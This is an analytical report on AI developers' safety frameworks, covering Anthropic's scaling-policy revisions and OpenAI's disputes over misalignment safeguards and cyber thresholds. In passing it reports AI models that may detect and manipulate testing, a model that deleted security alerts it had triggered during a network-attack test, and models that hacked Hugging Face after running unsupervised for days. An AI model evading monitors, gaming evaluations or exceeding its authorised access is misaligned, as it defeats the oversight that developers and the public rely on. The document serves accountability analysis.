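- Three concern its safety roadmap. Anthropic must publish it, keep old versions online and report whether it met its goals.
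- Three concern the policy itself. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, record the changes and keep the current version on its website.

All ten are procedural. The policy also has about eight substantive promises, including the two to delay, and a reader could not tell from public documents whether Anthropic has kept any of them. The most testable is a promise to keep filters against biological and chemical misuse "at least as robust" as Anthropic's original filters. Researchers could attack a released model and compare the results with what Anthropic published about the originals, although they would have to agree on what makes two attacks comparable.

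The other six companies add about eight promises that any reader can check. OpenAI has three, including the 30-day deadline in its Frontier Governance Framework and the duty to acknowledge publicly that it has relaxed a safeguard because of a rival. xAI has two, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have one each, and Google DeepMind has none. Of the eighteen in total, only xAI's 50% limit is substantive. Dividing the clauses differently would change the total, and the count for five of the companies depends on what the study recorded, but a few overlooked clauses would not change the balance much.

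Some other promises are just as definite, but outsiders can't see whether they are kept. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, update its board quarterly on reports of noncompliance, and get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose. Amazon says it sends results above a threshold to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Anyone with the records could check these steps without judging how dangerous the model was.

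Substantive promises can be definite too, at least in security. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, which an auditor could confirm. The best score among the twelve companies was 74% for measures against theft, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. The researchers suggest that companies did better on theft because they could borrow established cybersecurity protocols, while safe deployment of AI has no equivalent. If so, part of the vagueness reflects missing knowledge, but that doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils.

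Some procedural promises also depend on a determination. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model it uses only internally within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information, but its own officials decide whether both conditions hold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review in other cases.

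The definition of "highly capable" shows that a threshold can contain numbers and still require judgment. A model qualifies "if we determine" that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research. Dramatic acceleration means two years' progress in one, compared with both the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models and the pace Anthropic would expect, in each case without much help from AI. The expected pace has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without that help.

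Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. In July, it specified that a model would not qualify if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Disputes about what the policy means go first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and so helps decide both what the policy requires and whether a release meets it.

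## Why do developers say that judgment cannot be avoided?

Anthropic's officers did not always have this much discretion. The first version of the company's policy, from September 2023, set several definite rules for testing models. Anthropic dropped or loosened many of them thirteen months later, and its explanations are a detailed record of why developers think they need judgment. The argument goes roughly like this:

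1. Developers cannot measure danger directly. They test for things that tend to go with it, such as knowledge of virology.
2. The tests expire quickly, because newer models pass them all and researchers find better ways to draw out what a model can do.
3. A fixed trigger based on such tests will sometimes fire for a harmless model and sometimes fail to fire for a dangerous one.
4. A precise rule written years in advance may commit the developer to something that turns out to matter little for safety.

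Developers conclude that someone must weigh all the evidence when a model is ready, instead of applying a formula written earlier. This reasoning is about how to make the decision, and developers would need a separate argument to show that they should make it alone, keep their reasons private or change the criteria whenever they like.

### The rules that Anthropic dropped in 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that goes back to the first version. Version 2.0, from October 2024, loosened the testing rules more than any other version.

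| Rule in version 1 | What it required | What replaced it in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold buffer | Tests that give warning while a model is still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold | Informal estimates of how further scaling and research will affect the model's abilities |
| 1% compute rule | Using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities | Effort that matches what potential adversaries would make |
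| Autonomous-replication trigger | Stricter safeguards automatically, once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and adapt without help | More tests, and faster preparation of stronger safeguards |
| Prespecified tests | Running tests chosen in advance | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold |

Anthropic gave several reasons for these changes but cited immature science only for the change to the buffer. The buffer guarded against a model crossing a threshold between two rounds of tests. To comply, Anthropic had to predict how a model would perform after a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. In 2024, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the right buffer. If so, nobody could have said whether a given test satisfied the rule, even though its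 number looked exact. But uncertainty about the right size of a buffer can also be a reason to choose a larger one.

The 1% rule concerned elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, extra training and software tools. It set the amount of effort in advance, so that testers could not report a low score after barely trying. Anthropic objected that specific methods go out of date. A cheap new prompting technique may reveal more than a large budget spent on old ones, so matching an adversary's effort is closer to what matters. But that standard is harder to check, because nobody can look up how hard an adversary would try. Anyone with the company's accounts could have confirmed the 1%.

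Anthropic chose the replication trigger while it was still working out what the threats were. It later dropped the trigger because it decided that replication abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards. At the same time, it added a new threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The replication trigger is a good example of an early rule that would have imposed stricter safeguards when they were not needed. But a mistaken level is a reason to choose a better one, and does not show that the consequence should no longer be automatic.

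On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also keeps an admission from October 2024 that it had fallen short of version 1 in four ways:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.
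- Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It then extended the testing interval to six months.

The late tests support the developers' argument, because Anthropic used the three days to improve its elicitation and this counted as a failure under a strict deadline. Critics can point to the weak elicitation, since poor technique can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic could identify both shortfalls because it could compare its conduct with a definite rule, which would be much harder to do with an "informal estimate".

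### How the automated-research threshold changed

Anthropic has made four revisions to the threshold it added in 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

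By early 2026, the lower level had become hard to rule out. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

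Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold, close to the old AI R&D-5, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to producing the affirmative case. Anthropic therefore removed a threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it.

The new wording was also ambiguous, because "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026, and gave an example that shows why the choice matters. In the example, computing power normally triples each year, and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so doubling the rate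 of progress means an 81-fold gain in a single year.

Suppose that AI tools double researchers' productivity, and that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year. Computing power still triples, so the total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal pace. The model would then have reached the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 and missed it on the other. On its update page, Anthropic describes the change as a clarification that does not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes".

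The July revision, in version 3.4, excluded cases where AI tools offset a slowdown without speeding up overall progress. For example, the model would not qualify if a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI tools brought it back to normal. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case the trend might continue without accelerating.

Both revisions fit that purpose, but they also excluded cases that a broader reading would have included, so a sceptic could see them as an attempt to keep the company's models below the threshold. However, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic soon declared that it had met the revised threshold, in an amended prospectus on 10 November. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed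 from current models.

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Zinner checked the policy page in November and found no dated entry after the August risk report.

### What tests can show now

The evidence that testing is difficult has grown since 2024. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still fail to produce it in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

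Tests of research ability have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

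Anthropic's threshold now depends on the pace of progress across many models, which is no easier to measure. In November, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A trigger of exactly two times would fall well inside that range, so small changes in method could determine whether it was met.

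Elicitation matters as much as it did under Anthropic's 1% rule. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. The figure is loose, but if it is roughly right, an outsider could test the same model as its developer and find it much less capable. A score depends on both the model and the effort testers put into it, and a rule that specifies only the score leaves out that effort.

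Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and could then behave better than they would in ordinary use or hide what they can do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its policy, the company also warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

Some of these objections to simple triggers also apply to judgment. If a model hides an ability during a test, a panel that relies on the result may reach the wrong conclusion, just as a formula would. Experts can also be wrong without any deception. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it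 had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

An immature science gives a developer reason to doubt its own determinations. The developer could respond by giving itself more discretion, or by applying stricter safeguards until it knows more. Anthropic did the second in May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards against biological misuse without having shown that they were necessary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sarcastically asks whether anyone expects a company to withhold models that it can't evaluate.

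### Karnofsky and Mowshowitz on hard commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, made a broader case against hard commitments in February 2026. He argued that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the right thing later if the company predicted the future badly, although it makes doing the wrong thing harder if the company predicted well. He had come to think that good commitments were harder to write than he once believed.

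According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's old policy pushed the company to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) about chemical and biological weapons. That goal was hard but achievable, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy.

The results for security were mixed. Staff concentrated on preventing theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and may have neglected less interesting measures that protect against many kinds of attack. At the next level, the policy seemed to call for protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky saw no way to achieve in time without a pause that might last years. The goal was so remote that it created little urgency, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or keep improving security gradually.

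Karnofsky also opposed a company pausing on its own, partly because it may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. If it paused during that period, he expected others to dismiss the alarm and rivals to carry on. He preferred public goals that are ambitious but achievable, with embarrassment as the main penalty for missing them.

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its old commitments, but he argues that a company should still face consequences for breaking a promise, even one it should never have made, because other people relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Drake Thomas, another employee, accepts in the same post that he and his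 colleagues showed poor judgment in making the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be. But he defends the change itself, saying it was "extremely hard" to specify sensible thresholds years in advance.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Karnofsky has misunderstood what made the commitments work. Nobody could force Anthropic to comply, so the only penalty for breaking them was people's anger. Karnofsky treats that anger as a sign that the commitments had become too rigid. Mowshowitz replies that public goals are helpful but are "weak precommitment devices" once a company no longer wants to meet them. Chris Painter of METR, whom he quotes, worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

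Karnofsky makes a good case that some of Anthropic's old commitments were badly chosen. He does less to explain why anyone should rely on the new ones, since a company can always conclude later that a burdensome promise was a mistake.

One of his predictions has some support. He expected Anthropic to find it easier to be candid about risk once candour no longer carried a drastic penalty. Under version 2.2, he thought, reaching AI R&D-5 would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Under version 3.4, reaching the similar new threshold mainly requires security projects, monitoring and reports, and Anthropic has declared that it reached this threshold. Anthropic may have had another reason for candour, because it made the declaration in a prospectus, and companies that mislead investors can face legal liability. Anthropic also gave up a constraint on itself, since the declaration did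 not automatically require a pause.

### What precision costs and buys

Lawyers have argued for much longer about a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers set a speed limit before anyone drives, whereas under a standard drivers have to predict what a court will later decide "excessive" means.

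Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. The extra work is usually worthwhile when the same situation arises often, because lawmakers do it once and everyone else benefits. Standards suit rare and varied situations. A company makes few decisions about its most capable models, and each model differs from the last, so Kaplow's reasoning supports using standards to judge whether a model is dangerous, and rules for testing intervals, publication dates and other steps that recur in much the same form.

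Precision also has a drawback when the rule doesn't fit the case. In 1927, in a case about a driver killed at a railway crossing, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained that where the view is poor, a driver who gets out may learn nothing useful, and a train may arrive while he walks back to his car. The court limited Holmes's rule and left a jury to decide whether the driver in this second case had been careful enough.

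This is close to the developers' complaint about fixed triggers, and Cardozo largely accepted it. The court made the criterion more flexible, but someone other than the driver still decided whether the driver had been careful. A developer that writes "when we determine" gets the flexibility of a standard without the outside decision-maker that normally comes with one.

Precision also helps a developer that wants to be believed, because outsiders can check a date or a score. A framework can use both rules and standards. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger milder precautions. A false alarm would then do less harm, so the threshold would not have to be as accurate.

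### Does immaturity justify the rest?

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate, which Anthropic considers probably the best long-term arrangement. The reason it gives for not doing this yet is that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its reports, not that uncertain science makes the developer the best judge. That is a fair reason for delay, but it will get weaker as reviewers gain experience. GovAI argues that Anthropic could speed this up by committing to work with such organisations, and that in the meantime it is "grading its own homework".

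An outside judge would have to work with the same imperfect tests, but would have less to lose from an inconvenient answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, later read its wider findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz. Outsiders could still reach a view under flexible criteria, but the criteria left room for them to reach different ones.

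The immaturity of the tests is an even weaker argument for keeping reasons private, because the explanation matters more when the tests are less conclusive. A reader needs only the limit and the score if a developer applies a fixed limit, but if the developer weighs many kinds of evidence, the reader needs to know what the evidence was and how much each part counted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Commercial and security concerns may justify some of this secrecy, but they would apply just as much if the tests were perfect. Anthropic's November determination is even harder to assess because it depends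 on forecasts. Zinner points out that the filing does not give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, or identify the models that would cause it.

The argument supports amendments, since a developer should be able to act on what it learns. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company's governance has to agree. Karnofsky objects that revision is harder than it sounds, noting that he began pushing for version 3 a year before it appeared. But the company can make smaller changes quickly and at times that suit it.

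On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to withstand, and it put the standard into effect the same month. It said that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users jailbreaking a model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but it is a claim about likely attackers, and immature testing does not explain why Anthropic had to make the change just before the standard applied. Anthropic could have kept the old standard for the models it was about to release and used the new one for later models.

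## What happened when OpenAI was accused of skipping a required safeguard?

Anthropic loosened its security standard by amending its policy. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of avoiding a requirement without amending its policy, by reinterpreting a clause and presenting the new reading as the original meaning.

The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security against theft, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and, when OpenAI deploys the model on a large scale inside the company, safeguards against misalignment. These last safeguards protect against the model itself pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

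The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment and violated California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### OpenAI's reply

Much of the evidence for both sides comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of such models five months earlier. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it checked a model's actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

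In the same section, OpenAI noted that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring the misalignment safeguards before internal deployment for every model at High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

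A spokesperson gave the rest of OpenAI's defence to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, as did the researcher Steven Adler, who looked into OpenAI's explanations and found them unconvincing. The Midas Project said that if the rules really were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

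### Two readings of the same table

Each row of OpenAI's threshold table gives a capability level, the risk that comes with it, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. The row for High cybersecurity does contain the words "in conjunction with", but in the column on risks. Long-range autonomy has its own row in a second table, which covers Research Categories. These are abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track with formal thresholds.

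| Where in the framework | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
| High cybersecurity, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |
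| Long-range autonomy, response column | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a "misalignment" safeguards report |

OpenAI's reading depends on the link between the first two passages. The safeguards are supposed to be "risk-specific", so each one presumably addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. The only risk in that column that involves a model escaping OpenAI's control is the one that mentions autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, it cannot cause that kind of harm, and a safeguard against that harm would achieve little.

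This explains reasonably well why the safeguard is in the table, but less well when it applies. OpenAI attached one condition to the safeguard, large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy to the same line if it had wanted a second.

The separate row on long-range autonomy makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. That row is most naturally read as OpenAI's response to finding that a model has long-range autonomy. If such a model is also High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. That already covers a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the line in the cybersecurity row adds very little. It is also unclear why OpenAI included the line for cybersecurity but not for biology, since the autonomy row treats them alike. OpenAI could answer that the autonomy row lists only "potential"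 responses, and that the cybersecurity line makes one of them mandatory.

The best evidence for the critics is in an appendix, where OpenAI lists claims it could establish to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is reliable oversight of what the model does. Another is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement. If the requirement never applied to models without autonomy, OpenAI would not need to make that claim.

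On OpenAI's reading, it can leave out the safeguards unless it finds that the model is autonomous. On the critics' reading, it can leave them out only if it produces evidence that the model is not autonomous or establishes one of the other claims.

Before the dispute began, at least one outsider seems to have read the framework the way the critics do. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, Stein-Perlman described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. He made the remark in passing and may not have considered whether autonomy was a further condition.

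Overall, the critics have the better reading. But the framework is less clear than Calvin and Mowshowitz suggest, because the words OpenAI relies on appear right beside the safeguard.

### Could OpenAI measure autonomy?

If OpenAI's reading is correct, its defence depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and had to use proxies. The only proxy it named was TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Since OpenAI had no settled threshold, it is hard to see what score would have contradicted its conclusion.

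The system card also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. Its predecessor completed 53%. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". According to the system card, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

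In one scenario, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. It was following instructions to attack the network, so this is not evidence of misalignment, but getting around a monitor is the kind of ability that OpenAI describes in the risk column.

Some evidence also supported OpenAI, which may well have been right about the model. The security company Irregular gave the model a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a complete cyberattack unaided, so these failures are evidence that the model lacked it.

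But OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways within one document. For cybersecurity, it applied a rule-out standard, using the stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence that the model had the ability as a reason not to require the safeguards. Apollo Research, which tested the model's capacity for sabotage, warned that the model's progress might weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of that type.

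Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have treated the model as High in autonomy until it could rule that out. This is sensible advice, but version 2 does not clearly require it, because OpenAI has not defined a High level for long-range autonomy. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had criticised the ad hoc way Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 for release, and Calvin asked why the same criticism did not apply to OpenAI's determination about autonomy.

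OpenAI later had reason to trust such tests less. On 20 July, it reported that its existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour that a model built to work alone for very long periods showed during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. This was a different model, so the episode does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

### How the judgment about autonomy protected the reading

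OpenAI's defense relied on two claims, that the clause depended on autonomy and that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous. If either claim was wrong, OpenAI was required to apply the safeguards, but its position was still difficult to challenge.

On the critics' reading, outsiders could make most of the case from public statements. OpenAI had announced that it was treating the model as High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that using the model helped the company ship it faster, so staff were clearly working with it. OpenAI had also conceded that its monitoring fell short. It could still have argued that its internal deployment was not large-scale, or that the model's good behaviour under monitoring satisfied the requirement, but it based its public defence on autonomy instead.

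OpenAI's reading adds a condition that outsiders could not check. To show a breach under that reading, a critic would have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself had no robust test for. OpenAI therefore moved the argument from a published table and classification to its own experts' judgment.

The disputed reading helped OpenAI only because OpenAI had judged that the model was not autonomous. If OpenAI had found the model to be autonomous, both readings would have required the safeguards.

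A model that clearly met both conditions would be a better test of OpenAI's sincerity. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought such a model had appeared in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face after reportedly operating on their own for days. He told Nolan that OpenAI had denied in February that its model had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now".

By September, OpenAI had introduced something close to what the critics wanted. For Astra, it monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. This shows that such safeguards were feasible a few months after February, though it does not prove that OpenAI owed similar ones then. They were probably expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the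 overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, so a developer has a financial reason to read such requirements narrowly.

Ten months after calling the clause ambiguous, OpenAI still hasn't published the clearer wording it promised.

Mowshowitz also points out that a penalty would in effect punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A developer could respond by promising less. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, has a cybersecurity tier with much the same definition as High. But for models at that tier, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" instead of listing safeguards against misalignment.

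### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint was about this newer framework. In it, OpenAI describes four categories of risk:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

For most of these, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of the law and stressed that there was no assessment of loss of control.

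OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. This explains why OpenAI reported its results under that framework but doesn't identify any published tiers.

OpenAI never expressly promised to publish a tier for every category, which complicates the complaint. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation.

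In cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI may have omitted little more than the tier label. It describes Tier 3 for cyber offence in almost the same words as Critical in its Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely matches High in both areas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra announced that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so a reader can infer that it belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas, which corresponds to Tier 2.

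Readers cannot do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The closest is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI counts as one source of the risk, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models were below High in that category. But the tiers for loss of control also cover deception, evading monitors and working alone for long periods, so a model that is poor at AI research could still be good at hiding what it does.

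This is the strongest part of the complaint. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and it promises to publish details of its assessments at launch. If it published nothing about this assessment for Astra, it broke that promise, however safe the model was. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory", which could excuse a rough assessment but not the lack of one. OpenAI could better defend itself by arguing that its published material on Astra's misalignment safeguards counts as "details", since it never specified how much detail it would give.

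Neither complaint appears to have led to a public finding or a fine by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Why the September complaint is easier to test

A reader can assess the September complaint by comparing OpenAI's promise with the reports it published for three releases. The reader may have to decide what counts as "details", but does not need to know how capable Astra is. OpenAI could answer the complaint by showing where it had published the missing assessment. It had no equally simple answer in February, because even with the full results of its proxy tests, people would still have argued about whether those tests measured autonomy.

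The complaint that is easier to prove may be the less serious one. If OpenAI has already told the public that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, adding the words "Tier 3" would tell people almost nothing new. But the safeguards at issue in February were meant to stop a model from evading its developer's control, so leaving them out could matter a great deal if OpenAI had misjudged the model.

The complaints overlap on loss of control. OpenAI's Tier 3 for that risk describes a model that can operate autonomously for "extended, sustained periods", which is close to the ability OpenAI struggled to measure in February. If OpenAI published an assessment with each release, it would have to say publicly how autonomous it thought the model was. Critics could then cite that assessment the next time a safeguard depended on the model's autonomy.

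## Who could say whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold?

OpenAI has no settled threshold for long-range autonomy, but it does have one for Critical cybersecurity capability, and reaching it has a drastic consequence. In July 2026, two OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and outside experts argued that at least one of them must be Critical. In August and September, OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, was Critical, slowed its development and then released it.

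### What the threshold requires

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, working without human help, it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. The second is that, given only a "high level desired goal", it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish.

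If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security a Critical model needs. Several terms in the threshold are open to dispute.

| Term | What people could disagree about |
|---|---|
| "all severity levels" | Whether the model must exploit the gravest kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system |
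| "many" | How many systems, and how different they must be |
| "hardened" | How well defended a target must be |
| "critical systems" | Whether a popular web browser counts, or only something like a power grid |
| "novel" | Whether a new combination of known techniques is enough |
| "high level desired goal" | How much a person may tell the model before the attack stops being its own |

The first route is especially hard to prove because the model must meet all its conditions, so a doubter has to dispute only one. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high".

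### The models that hacked Hugging Face

One of the July models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High. The other was more capable, and OpenAI has neither released it nor named it publicly. On 25 July, Nolan asked several experts whether these models were Critical. Johnston, of the Midas Project, said "a plain reading of it would say yes", because the attack had run over a weekend without human direction and had chained several zero-day exploits. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Wildeford said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

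Johnston also gave the best argument against his own reading, which is that the exploits might not cover "all severity levels" and that a model might first have to show it could take over the core of an operating system. The word "many" is also a problem. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models hacked four services besides Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not name them, so nobody outside the company could judge how well defended they were.

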